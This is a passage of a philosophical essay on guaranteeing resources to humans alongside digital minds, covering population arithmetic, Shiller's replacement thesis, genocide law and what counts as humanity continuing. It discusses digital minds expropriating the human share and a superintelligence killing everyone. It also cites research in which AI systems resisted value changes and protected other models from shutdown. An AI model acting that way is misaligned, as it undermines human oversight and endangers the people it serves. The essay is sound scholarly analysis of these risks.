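- Existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, and distributes it broadly.

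The good life and the quadrillionth go to individuals, while the 10% goes to "incumbent humanity", which might mean only the people alive at the time or also include their descendants.

Guaranteeing each of eight billion people a quadrillionth of resources takes 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 0.0008% of the total, so 0.01% would be enough for 100 billion people. If everyone who is ever born has the same guarantee, however, births can use up any share. At 1% growth a year, eight billion people become 100 billion in ln(12.5)/ln(1.01), or about 254 years. A 10% share would last about 950 years, and the whole accessible universe would last about 1,180.

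This assumes that a person's quadrillionth returns to the common pool at death. If heirs kept it and every baby received a new one, even a stable population of eight billion people with 80-year lives would use up the remaining 92 billion shares in 920 years, because it would have 100 million births a year.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that past generations might count as equal beneficiaries, for example by having their wishes carried out. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion humans have ever been born. Giving each of the dead a quadrillionth of all resources would take nearly 0.011%, more than an entire 0.01% share. Their more modest suggestion, that the dead get more than 1% of whatever humanity receives, would fit easily within that share.

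A quadrillionth of 10²² stars is ten million stars, so the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars would provide shares for only about 10,000 people. Nobody could collect most of their share within a normal lifetime, so people would depend on the guarantee of a good life for food in the meantime. Giving everyone less doesn't solve the problem of population growth either. At one star each, 0.01% of resources would be enough for 10¹⁸ people, and today's population, growing at 1% a year, would reach that number in less than 1,900 years.

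Promising each person a fixed amount, with no limit on the number of people, means promising an unlimited amount. This isn't a forecast, since population growth is currently slowing, but the guarantee still needs either a cap on the number of claims or a fixed pool divided among however many people there are.

A population cap keeps the guarantee to each person but limits births, and whether that violates anyone's rights is a separate question. A fixed shared pool leaves people free to have children, but each person's share halves about every 70 years if the population grows 1% a year. This would be tolerable for a long time, since if humans had 0.01% of 10²² stars, each person would still have about 6,000 of them after a thousand years. But no particular amount per person would be safe, so the guarantee would protect the species rather than each person.

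A mixed scheme might work better, with parents giving each child part of their own share and a common fund ensuring that everyone has enough to live on. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something similar for voting, where people who could duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. Applying the same rule to human parents and to digital minds that copy themselves would also partly address the worry about favouritism.

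### What each floor costs over time

An individual floor needs a lot of resources at first and then none, because its beneficiaries die. A species floor can need very little each year, but it never ends. If people stop ageing, the individual floor becomes permanent too. Bostrom and Shulman list "extreme longevity" among the things advanced AI could give humans. The table shows the years of human life that each floor has to support, assuming that people alive today have an average of 40 years left.

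| Time elapsed | Individual floor, ordinary lifespans | Individual floor, if nobody now alive ever dies | Species floor of 40,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 320 billion | 8 trillion | 40 million |
| 1 million years | 320 billion | 8 quadrillion | 40 billion |
| 1 billion years | 320 billion | 8 quintillion | 40 trillion |

If people have ordinary lifespans, guaranteeing humanity's survival eventually takes more resources than protecting everyone alive today. If nobody dies, protecting the living takes 200,000 times as much every year.

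Longer lives also make it harder to keep both floors within a fixed budget. A stable population of eight billion has room for 100 million births a year if people live for 80 years, but eight million if they live for 1,000. Raising the limit to 100 billion people would bring births back to 100 million a year, but if nobody ever died, any limit would eventually stop births.

A rich enough society could supply the energy. A hundred billion people using 10,000 watts each would need 10¹⁵ watts, which is less than 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and about 2.5 trillionths of the Sun's output. The difficult period will probably come early, when humans and digital minds both depend on the Earth and nobody can yet collect much energy in space.

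### Whether the bargain would last

Shulman and Bostrom say that it is easier to describe a future in which both humans and digital minds do well than to stop one side from later violating the other's interests. Once digital minds are almost certain to win a fight, they may gain less from peace than from seizing the 0.01% of resources reserved for humans. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of those treaties as settlers came to outnumber Native Americans. Equal voting wouldn't protect the human share, because an enormous digital majority could vote to change the property laws.

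The speed of digital minds makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations happened as often as they have in history, but on a digital timescale, humans would have to survive an implausible number of them. Suppose digital minds live a thousand times faster than humans and have a serious upheaval once every 100 years of their own time. Humans would then see one about every five weeks, or 400 in 40 years. If each had a 1% chance of ending the guarantee, the guarantee would have about a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of lasting the 40 years.

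Their main proposal for preventing this is the "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, but this fails if one side can hide flaws that the other can't detect. Or the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. That protects the less capable side from hidden flaws, but it works only if that side can build a bot powerful enough to enforce the agreement. Humans would be the less capable side, so they would need to make the agreement early, while they could still understand it.

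Digital minds might have their own reasons to keep this guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to fall so low that obsolete digital minds couldn't live on them either. A mind that expected to become obsolete would have an interest in a rule protecting earlier generations. But the rule might have to cover many of them. If each of 10,000 obsolete generations kept 0.01% of the original total, nothing would be left for the next one. If each kept 0.01% of whatever remained, about 37% would be left.

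Minds that came into existence after the agreement may or may not be morally bound to honour it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any arrangement by asking whether we would accept it among humans in similar circumstances. They rely on the principles that beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Suppose a billion settlers promised a small island people that they could keep their island. The settlers' grandchildren never agreed to this, but most of us would think it wrong of them to take the island on the grounds that they could use it better. The bargain with humans seems to pass this test, at least if the humans need what they keep.

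A human share far beyond need is harder to defend. If humans were one mind in a billion and held 0.01% of resources, each would have about 100,000 times an equal share. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) makes a related objection to compromises that give AI systems some weight but less than humans, such as saving five humans over six robots but not over a hundred. If the robots in fact deserve equal consideration, the policy makes them second-class citizens. Reserving a share for humans is milder, because it doesn't discount anyone's interests in every decision, and abolishing it would make each digital mind only about 0.01% richer. Someone who adds up those small gains will still find the total enormous, but a contractualist will find that no individual has much to complain about.

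### Designing minds that accept it

Another way to make the bargain last is to build digital minds that want to keep it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority live well, support the arrangement and pass that support on to the successors they design. This might be safer than relying on enforcement, but a guarantee looks less fair when its beneficiaries have designed the minds giving up resources to agree to it.

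Few people object when parents teach children to respect existing customs, but many would object if parents edited an embryo's genes so that the child would always defer to them. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ from children in two ways. Parents could leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. And a child engineered to be loyal might have other desires that the loyalty suppressed, while designers might be able to build a digital mind without such conflict. Both points show that choosing a mind's preferences isn't always wrong, but having to choose doesn't justify programmers in choosing whatever suits them.

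Bostrom and Shulman accept in their later paper that consent isn't enough. Someone could engineer a mind to agree to misery, or find one unusually compliant mind and copy it into a huge exploited underclass. They think we should try not to create a mind that would probably have a miserable life, even if it would be glad to exist. So the split has to be fair to digital minds even if they have been built to like it. It could probably meet that standard if they had good lives and 99.99% of the resources. It would be much harder to justify building minds that gave up their own lives whenever humans wanted something more.

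*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should at minimum be designed so that they can express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say if they want to leave their circumstances. This would make it easier to notice if digital minds were being treated badly under the bargain. The standards wouldn't be enough, because a mind that could refuse but had no inclination to would never show us that anything was wrong.

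Designing minds to uphold the bargain forever also conflicts with the moral doubt that helped to justify it. If people today might be wrong about who deserves what, they have a reason not to fix the answer in the preferences of everyone who comes after them. Bostrom and Shulman themselves warn against making too many specific and permanent choices early, especially ones that remove the will to reverse them. One way to limit the conflict is to make people's lives and means of living very hard to take away, since a mistake there couldn't be undone, and to let later generations reconsider whether humans should have 0.01% or 10% of the stars.

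## Does ending human births wrong anyone?

Reserving resources for humans keeps humanity going only if people continue to have children. Shiller thinks they should eventually stop and have artificial children instead. His proposal involves no killing, so it avoids the most repellent part of the utilitarian argument for replacement. If he is right, people ought to aim for the outcome in the Last Generation case, and a floor that guaranteed new human generations would hinder it.

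### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect they choose, so that these minds could fall in love, write novels and enjoy a beautiful proof. Shiller also assumes that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out the worst human traits. People grow stiff and forgetful with age, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution shaped them to survive, whether or not they were happy.

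His moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations whenever they would lose comparatively little by doing so, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it with a principle that most people accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, which forbids people to make themselves better off if doing so lowers the well-being of future generations by far more. Anyone who thinks it wrong to overheat the planet for profit accepts this second principle, even though the people who suffer from the heat would otherwise never have existed.

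Shiller then asks what could justify accepting a duty not to harm future generations while rejecting a duty to benefit them. One answer is that polluters make future lives worse, whereas people who refuse to make sacrifices only allow those lives to be less good. Shiller doubts that the difference between doing and allowing matters in itself. He thinks it seems to matter because it usually accompanies the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles mentions intentions.

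Another answer is that people may decline to raise well-being but may not lower it. This distinction makes sense for people now alive, since a thief leaves his victim with less than she had. But people who will live in 2200 have no well-being yet to lower. Today's choices affect who will exist then, so "don't lower their well-being" can only mean "don't choose the future with less well-being", which is the same instruction as "choose the future with more".

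Shiller also points out that most large policies will do both good and harm in the far future. A new railway might lift millions of people out of poverty over two centuries and also cause some deadly crashes. If only the harm counted, people would have to reject many policies that do far more good than harm.

The argument resembles one about choosing which child to have. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed the Principle of Procreative Beneficence, which says that parents should have whichever of their possible children is likely to have the best life. He had medical choices in mind, such as avoiding traits that would make a child's life worse. Shiller thinks the principle also seems to favour an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have the better life. It would support most of his argument, but he prefers a principle that covers every later generation,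 because a lasting utopia would keep producing benefits long after the first artificial children.

Shiller's conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once people can design creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, they should bring about human extinction so that land, energy and raw materials can support those creatures instead. Shiller finds it about as plausible that all animal life on Earth should be replaced too, since that would end the suffering of wild animals.

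Shiller claims only that replacement is the "good and decent thing" for humans to do as a species. His thesis doesn't justify forcing extinction on people who don't want it, and he doesn't ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or by each generation being much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have to live in relative comfort. He also leaves open how strong the moral reason for replacement is. People who went on having human children might do nothing wrong, and a right to reproductive autonomy might leave the choice to them.

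Shiller answers three objections. Some people think that imperfection gives human lives their depth, because an achievement means more when one could have failed. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures the chance to fail, and could even make them unlucky in love. He adds that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount of misery. Others would rather perfect humans than replace them. He replies that building new minds is probably easier than repairing old ones, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and land. The third objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He suggests keeping a token human population, and also argues that a large artificial population could live well on part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature.

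### How well the premises hold up

Much depends on whether the artificial successors would be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and ought to survive, but they want artificial successors ready in case something like a pandemic or runaway climate change wipes it out. They seem to allow for successors with no subjective experience. A commentary on their paper, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how many people would want to live extra years as if sleepwalking, unaware of anything they did, even if they became superb writers or chess players. Probably few would, and it is hard to see why a whole world of such minds would be worth much more.

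Machines that may not be conscious might still be good insurance. If a plague were about to kill everyone, people would lose little by leaving such machines behind to succeed them. Under Shiller's thesis, people would give up the human species for the sake of those machines, so they would need to be much surer that the machines were conscious.

Shiller accepts that people can reasonably doubt whether anyone could know that a machine was conscious, but he says this leaves the moral question untouched. The doubt does affect what people should do, because they could correct a mistake only for a limited time. If all births stopped in 2100, the youngest women would be about 45 in 2145, and after that humanity could continue only with stored eggs or embryos and a way to bring them to birth. If women instead had one child each on average, the population would roughly halve every generation. Falling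 from eight billion to 40,000, the top of Torres's range for the smallest lasting population, would take nearly 18 generations, or about 530 years, and people could change their minds at any point. So anyone who accepts the thesis but isn't sure about machine consciousness should prefer the gradual version.

The assumption that designers can easily leave out human vices also looks doubtful. Shiller's list of vices includes arbitrary bias based on group membership. Hendrycks cites research in which increasingly capable AI systems resisted arbitrary changes to their values, showed more affinity for systems that shared their traits, and acted to protect other models from shutdown. Hendrycks takes this as an early form of self-interest that extends to similar systems. This doesn't refute Shiller, since current systems may feel nothing and future designers may be more careful, but it is some evidence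 that minds can develop a preference for their own kind even if nobody wanted them to.

The moral premise is easier to resist than Shiller suggests. He looks for a moral difference between raising and lowering well-being, but someone could instead distinguish lives that meet a decent standard from lives that don't. Contractualists can say that a woman born on a ruined planet in 2200 has a complaint, even if she would otherwise never have existed. A man born that year who has a good, ordinary human life can't complain that a happier digital mind could have existed instead, and the digital mind can't complain because nobody created it. This view explains why ruining the climate is wrong, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to replace humans.

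Shiller could fairly reply that people should care about more than a decent minimum. If one generation could cure cancer for everyone after it at a small sacrifice, it should do so. But "improving the well-being of future generations" can mean either making the world better for whoever will live in it, as a cure for cancer would, or filling the world with beings who are easier to make happy. Many people who feel strongly about curing cancer see little reason to choose future beings on that basis.

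Which beings come to exist still matters to some degree, though. Most people think the woman in Parfit's example should wait three months and have a different child, one without the disabling condition. If a small sacrifice would give a couple a healthier child, they have some reason to make it. That lends Shiller's argument some support, but much weaker support for giving up human children entirely, because that sacrifice would not be small.

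The phrase "comparatively low cost" can be read in two ways. It could mean low in proportion to the benefit. At the earlier example's ratio of 120 to 1, the energy that would support one human child for 80 years could instead give digital minds 9,600 years of life. Almost any human sacrifice would then count as low, including the grief of people who badly want children and never have them, and human wishes would matter less as digital minds became more efficient. If the cost must instead be low in absolute terms, the principle requires little of people who badly want human children, and the thesis applies mainly to people who don't want them or would be just as happy raising artificial ones. Shiller's requirement that the last humans live in relative comfort suggests something closer to the absolute reading, but that reading gives him less reason to expect humanity to end.

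Savulescu's principle is also a poor fit. It concerns which child a couple should have, not whether they should have one, and it compares how good each child's life would be regardless of the resources it would need. A digital mind that was no happier than a human but needed a tenth of the resources would have no advantage under this principle. Total utilitarians would favour ten such minds over one human, but Shiller's thesis doesn't support that choice, because it requires the artificial lives to be significantly better as well as more efficient.

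His limits would probably also prevent extinction. If 95% of people had only artificial children and the other 5% kept having human ones, that 5% would still be 400 million people, and their descendants could keep humanity going indefinitely. The number still having human children would fall below 40,000 only if all but about one person in 200,000 agreed to stop. So ending humanity voluntarily would require nearly everyone to agree, provided that the people who refuse are free to have children and can afford to raise them.

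### Liberty, support and a collective good

People who say that a floor for humans should protect reproduction could mean three things. They might mean each person's liberty to have children, which others respect by not interfering. They might mean a claim to the resources needed to raise children, which somebody has to provide. Or they might mean the continuation of humanity as a collective good, which benefits many people but which no particular person has a duty to supply.

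A small language can die out whether or not anyone has wronged its speakers. A government that forbids parents to speak the language to their children violates their liberty. A government that promised schooling in the language and then closes the schools fails to give the support it owes. If the families choose to switch to a bigger language, their own may die out, and many people may be sorry about it, but no parent has wronged anyone.

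Births could come to an end in the same three ways:

| What happens | Liberty to have children | Claim to support | Continuation of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government forbids births | Violated | Nobody has a child to support | Lost |
| Births are legal, but most people can't afford children | Kept in law, though many can't use it | Violated | At risk |
| People freely have few or no children | Kept | Kept | Lost if it goes on long enough, but nobody breaks a duty |

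A ban on births wrongs living people who want children, even if it leaves them rich and comfortable, and even though the unborn have no claim to exist. A cap can be different, because if a fixed share of resources can support only so many people, a limit of two children per couple might be the fairest way to ensure that every child has enough. It still restricts people's liberty, but it does so to protect the children who will be born. A ban meant to free up energy for new digital minds can't be justified this way, because those minds have no claim to exist either.

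If people who want children end up without them, the most likely reason is that they can't afford them. This could happen without any law against having babies if wages fell to the cost of running a machine. Suppose a government gave every adult just enough food and energy to live on. A couple who had a baby would have to feed three people on two people's rations, so the policy would protect each living adult but in effect penalize having children.

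Raising a child always costs money, so cost alone can't show that people are priced out of having children. A reasonable test is whether people living on the guaranteed minimum could raise a child without anyone in the family falling below it. The simplest way to pass the test is to extend the guarantee to each child from birth, and to cover pregnancy and the time parents spend on care. This would remove the price barrier without making anyone have children. A floor that protected people born in the future as well as those now living would therefore do a good deal for humanity's survival, even if it didn't mention the species.

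It is much harder to say whom a voluntary fall in births would wrong. Possible children have no complaint if, as person-affecting views hold, nobody has a claim to be created. Older people who hoped for successors may be disappointed, but their hopes don't oblige anyone else to become a parent. The youngest generation may have a better case. Suppose 100 children are born in the last year of human births. When they grow up, they may want families but find few possible partners and no midwives or schools. Nobody meant to harm them, and each couple that stayed childless was within its rights. But a society that foresaw this could store sperm, eggs and embryos and maintain maternity care, so that the last children would have a real choice about having families.

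Whether a fall in births is voluntary also depends on how it comes about. Suppose a company sells digital companions designed to be more charming than any human partner, and births fall by half. If people know what they are choosing and could easily do something else, their choice is probably free, though regrettable. If the company designs the companions to discourage their owners from starting families, it is interfering with the owners' liberty, even though they seem to be choosing freely.

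### How the law separates these ideas

Lawmakers have already had to decide whether destroying a group is a different wrong from killing its members. On 11 December 1946 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the resolution *The crime of genocide* (1946) without a vote. It defines genocide as "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups" and compares this with homicide, which denies individuals the right to live. Its reasons for condemning genocide include the shock to humanity's conscience and the loss of the cultural contributions the group would have made.

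When one people ends, the rest of humanity loses that people's contributions. If everyone stopped having children, no humans would be left to feel the loss, although digital minds might feel it. So this reason doesn't extend easily from the end of one people to the end of all. The idea that a group has a right to exist extends more easily, but the resolution states that right without explaining it.

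The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations adopted two years later, lists the acts that count as genocide when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. One is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". A government could therefore commit genocide without killing anybody. It could, for example, sterilise the members of a minority and let them live out long, comfortable lives, which would be a Last Generation case for that minority.

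But the clause covers only measures that somebody imposes, so a people who chose to have no children would not be victims of genocide. The price barrier is neither clearly imposed nor clearly chosen. The Convention also covers inflicting conditions of life on a group that are "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", and a deliberate policy of starving families out of existence might qualify. A market in which digital minds happened to outbid human parents for food and energy would not, because nobody would have set out to destroy the group.

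A plan to end all human births might also fall outside the legal definition of genocide. Humanity isn't a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, and someone who sterilised everyone for the sake of efficiency would not be targeting any particular people as such. A court might still decide that destroying every group includes destroying each one. Whatever the legal answer, applying the plan to everyone would not make it seem any better.

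The United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) deals with individuals, and it covers the freedom to found a family and support for families in separate articles. Article 3 gives everyone a right to life. Article 16 gives men and women of full age the right to marry and found a family. Article 25 gives people a right to a standard of living adequate for themselves and their families, and entitles mothers and children to special care. No article obliges anyone to have children or gives humanity a right to continue.

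Article 16 does treat the family as more than a private matter, calling it the "natural and fundamental group unit of society" and entitling it to protection by society and the state. Utrecht University's *Article 16* explains that people at the time saw marriage as both a couple's free choice and a building block for society. That gives a government reason to make family life possible, but the right still belongs to the men and women who might want a family.

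Article 29 allows laws to restrict these rights in order to secure the rights of others and to meet the "just requirements of morality, public order and the general welfare" in a democratic society. A cap on births that kept every child fed might qualify. Shiller doesn't use Article 29 to justify a ban on births, and he couldn't, because his artificial creatures would not yet be "others" with rights.

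The legal texts don't settle the moral question, since lawmakers can be wrong and these were writing about humans, not digital minds. But they do show that people can treat the destruction of a group as a serious wrong in itself without giving the group a right to demand that anyone have children. A floor for humans could likewise forbid anyone to impose an end to human births, guarantee parents the means to raise children, and let people decide for themselves whether to have them.

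### Whether digital minds may copy themselves freely

If humans may have as many children as they like, it seems unfair to forbid digital minds to copy themselves. But unlimited copying would soon exhaust any basic income the two groups shared. Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this would require treating the groups unequally, restricting digital reproduction in ways that would infringe reproductive liberty if applied to humans, or some combination of the two.

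Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules people would accept if humans had the same abilities as digital minds. Suppose anyone could step into a machine and make exact adult copies of themselves. A rich candidate could make a million supporters the week before an election, and someone with no money could make a thousand people who would need food that day. Any society would very likely regulate this. They suggest requiring people to post a bond for each person they create, having them share one vote with their copies, or allocating reproductive permits by quota. If people would accept such rules for humans who could duplicate themselves, it may be acceptable to apply them to digital minds who can.

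The case for limiting reproduction depends on how quickly a being can reproduce, whether or not it is human. If one digital mind copied itself and every copy did the same once a day, there would be more than eight billion of them after 33 days. A human population growing at 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". If each person held a fixed share of resources, steady growth of 1% a year could use up a 0.01% allocation in 254 years, and the argument for limiting digital copying would then apply to human births too.

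Bostrom and Shulman compare this with laws on election spending. Billionaires have the same right to free speech as everyone else, but a society may limit their spending on political advertising, because money lets them drown out other people. The limit doesn't imply that billionaires matter less. Similarly, a digital mind could have the same moral status as a human and still face stricter rules on copying, because copying is so much easier for it.

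Who does the copying also matters. Companies will probably create many digital minds to use as workers or to sell as virtual friends. A law limiting how many they may create would restrict their business, not anyone's reproductive liberty. Bostrom and Shulman see a further reason for such laws. Human parents usually love their children, but a profit-seeking firm may have no such feelings for the minds it creates, so someone else has to make sure those minds have decent lives. Enforcing this could mean inspecting private computers, which would be intrusive, but no more so than child protection is for some families.

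It is harder to say how much a digital mind loses from a limit on copying itself for its own reasons. People who want a child usually want to raise somebody new, and an exact copy is not obviously somebody new. Hendrycks thinks identical copies add little because they carry the same pattern, but become distinct as they gather different memories. If so, a society could allow brief copying but require permission for copies that would go on to live their own lives. A mind could then split into a thousand copies to finish a job and merge them the same afternoon without permission.

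This depends on how much near-identical lives are worth. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers whether extra lives very similar to existing ones add less value than different lives would, or none, but offers no fully satisfactory answer. It also warns against using the idea to shape human societies, since any two human lives may be too different for it to apply. That warning matters for a floor because, if similar lives did count for less, someone could otherwise argue that the world has more than enough ordinary humans.

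Some digital minds might want real offspring, different from themselves, as deeply as any human does. A general ban on their reproduction would then be as wrong as a general ban on human births. A limit on how fast they reproduce would be easier to defend, provided it followed a rule that humans could also accept.

A neutral rule that doesn't price out human births is surprisingly hard to find. If everyone who created a new mind, including human parents, had to post a bond large enough to cover its needs, price would again keep poor people from having children. Quotas have a similar problem if people can sell their permits. Companies that wanted more digital minds could buy permits from people who needed money, and human births would dwindle even though each sale looked voluntary.

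A rule could give each being one publicly funded successor and require a bond for any more. A human couple could then have two children without any money of their own. If a digital mind could run for a million years, its successor would have to wait until it ended, or the two would need twice the resources indefinitely. The same would apply to humans who had stopped ageing. The rule would also have to deny a successor to anyone who caused a mind's death, or companies could erase old digital minds to make room for new ones.

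Even this rule assumes that there is enough for everyone already alive. If each new human child meant that existing digital minds had to stop running for lack of energy, it would be hard to say that the parents' liberty came first. A couple may not take food from a starving neighbour to have a baby, because the neighbour has a claim to go on living and a child not yet conceived does not. Humans can reasonably object to giving up children so that someone can create more digital minds, but they have a much weaker objection to waiting a few years while there isn't enough energy for the minds that already exist.

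## Would digital descendants count as humanity continuing?

Suppose humans have reserved 0.01% of all resources for "humanity", and the last biological human dies in 2200, leaving behind a billion digital minds who grew up speaking Portuguese or Hindi, enjoy human jokes and call her their grandmother. If those minds count as human, they inherit the share and humanity continues; otherwise, humanity has ended and the species floor has failed. The events are the same in both cases, so what a species floor protects depends on who counts as human.

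### Narrow and wide definitions

In the narrow sense, humanity is the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom uses a wider sense, defining an existential risk as a threat to the survival of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential for desirable development. Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that people create. Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological.

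On a minimal definition, human extinction has happened if humans once existed and later none do. Torres points out that if "humans" means Earth-originating intelligent life, a superintelligence could kill all eight billion people without causing human extinction, because it is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, whether humanity had gone extinct would depend on the machine's moral status and on whether it counted as our descendant. If it qualified, the killing would be more like a genocide than the murder of everyone.

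Bostrom could still call this an existential catastrophe if the machine went on to fill the Earth with something worthless, because it would have destroyed the potential for desirable development. But that objection depends on the future being bad. If the machine built a good future, the only thing left to object to would be the killing.

In *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. The Last Generation case is terminal but not final. A floor that guarantees new human generations prevents both, but someone who fears only final extinction does not need that guarantee.

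People can therefore agree that we should prevent human extinction and mean very different things by it. Torres gives the example of a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to turn people into something better. The transhumanist could accept the wide definition while working to replace *Homo sapiens* with a new species, which a person with the narrow definition wants to prevent.

### If a superintelligence killed everyone

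Torres asks why it would be bad if a superintelligence killed everyone. Ord estimates about a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Torres is sceptical of such predictions and uses the scenario only to compare moral views.

Nearly everybody accepts what Torres calls the consensus view, that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or die early. They disagree about whether the loss of humanity itself would make it worse. On a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the share of humanity killed, the line rises with each death until it reaches 100%. Equivalence theorists think it then goes flat, because nobody is left to harm, while further-loss theorists think it jumps. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100%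 of people dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%.

Pro-extinctionists consider a world without humans better than the present one, but most still condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that being born is always a harm, accepts "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but rejects "killing-extinction". However, a small group called the Gaia Liberation Front has urged people to wipe out humanity with engineered germs.

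A superintelligence might also kill everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Some equivalence theorists agree with Epicurus that death doesn't harm the person who dies, so they would struggle to say what was bad about this. Others would count the years of life people lost. Supporters of an individual floor need to count those years too, because otherwise the floor would guarantee people only a painless death.

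Torres concentrates on a superintelligence with no moral value of its own, which makes the further losses easy to see. Many of these losses would disappear if the successors were conscious and decent, because such successors could have happy lives, finish our scientific theories, act for moral reasons and remember the dead. Torres also quotes Scheffler's list of things that would vanish with us, including graceful dancing, warm family celebrations and hilarious jokes. These are harder to pass on, since a successor would have to be a lot like us to find our jokes funny.

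The numbers cited in warnings about extinction also depend on whether digital descendants count as humanity. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. The estimate of 10⁵⁸ future minds, about 2 × 10⁴³ times as many, counts digital people throughout the universe. Someone moved mainly by the larger figure is worried about losing digital descendants, and could accept the end of *Homo sapiens* if it didn't put those descendants at risk.

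### Artificial offspring

If a successor has to be like us, people could try to build one that is. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that doing so could make our own lives more meaningful. He starts from Scheffler's claim that our projects depend on people outliving us, but he counts any "human-like beings" as carrying on what Scheffler calls the collective afterlife. His argument has five steps:

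1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our present lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to maintain what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to ensure a collective afterlife.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to ensure one that sustains meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

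To defend replacing "human" with "human-like", Danaher uses Scheffler's case of a world in which everyone is infertile. People would despair even though most of the missing children would have been strangers', so having one's own genetic descendants can't be what matters. Danaher concludes that what matters is a shared way of life, with similar values, projects and ways of thinking. But strangers' children are human too, so the case shows that people care about more than their own families. It doesn't show whether they care that the next generation is human.

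Danaher offers a better test, in which the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and a disaster will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He expects people to find this as upsetting as the same disaster befalling human children. Perhaps they would, but that doesn't make the androids a substitute for human children. A father may be equally devastated by the death of either of his children without thinking that the survival of one made up for losing the other.

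He gives several reasons for thinking artificial offspring might be better. They could cross interstellar space without food or oxygen, inherit no genetic diseases and be less weak-willed than we are. Creating them would not require pregnancy. But he says their abilities should be within the human range or only slightly beyond it, because very different beings might stop caring about our projects. This limits how much designers can improve them. A being that never ages or falls ill has little use for medicine, and may not understand much of our poetry about death. Danaher replies that the desire for knowledge, art and the relief of suffering doesn't depend on having a biological body.

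Danaher says that we can only infer consciousness in other people from how they behave, and that we should do the same for artificial offspring. The inference is weaker for machines. Other people have brains like ours and learned to talk about pain partly by being in pain, whereas a system trained on human conversation might talk convincingly about pain whether or not it felt any.

His conclusion is compatible with a species floor. He says human births could continue alongside artificial ones, and that his argument gives people a reason to create artificial offspring but not an overriding duty to do so.

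### Successors as insurance

*Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), by Lavazza and Vilaça, is more cautious still. It proposes keeping artificial successors ready in case humanity dies out. Engineers would give an AI system as much human knowledge as possible and train it to behave as humans do at their best, without uploading anyone's mind. Lavazza and Vilaça cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4, a model now several generations old, took a personality test and played games that measure trust, fairness and cooperation. Its results closely resembled those of people sampled from many countries.

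This shows that a machine can act like a typical person, but the proposal depends on machines preserving what is valuable about people. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that value may require consciousness. They argue that even unconscious successors could bear witness to what humans had done, and might eventually create conscious machines or restart the processes that first produced conscious life on Earth. Unconscious successors would then be valuable mainly for what they might lead to.

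In his commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler suggests that the effort might be better spent on preventing extinction. He also doubts that successors would work as insurance if a hostile superintelligence caused the extinction, since it would probably want their computers for itself. If friendly AI were strong enough to protect the successors, it should also be strong enough to save us.

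Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that people can try to prevent human extinction and also think about successors, who matter only if prevention fails. They reject creating successors in order to hasten our extinction. They also suggest hybrids of computer chips and brain organoids (small, lab-grown models of brain tissue) because these may have a better chance of being conscious.

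Erler's objection about superintelligence is convincing, but it doesn't apply to a plague or a ruined climate. The proposal is also the easiest of these to combine with both floors. Lavazza and Vilaça call human extinction the worst-case scenario, so they must think that the successors would preserve something valuable but would not prevent the loss of humanity.

### Four kinds of descendant

Asking what each of us is helps decide which descendants would be "us". Sauchelli compares two kinds of answer in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, so a person lasts as long as that organism does. Psychological accounts instead treat each of us as a mind that continues over time through things such as memory, character and plans. Many people think that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would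 go with it, which supports the psychological answer.

If a disease permanently erased everyone's memories but left their bodies healthy, animalists would say that eight billion people had survived with a terrible illness. On some psychological accounts, all of them would have ceased to exist, even though their bodies could still reproduce and so meet a floor that requires only the biological species to survive.

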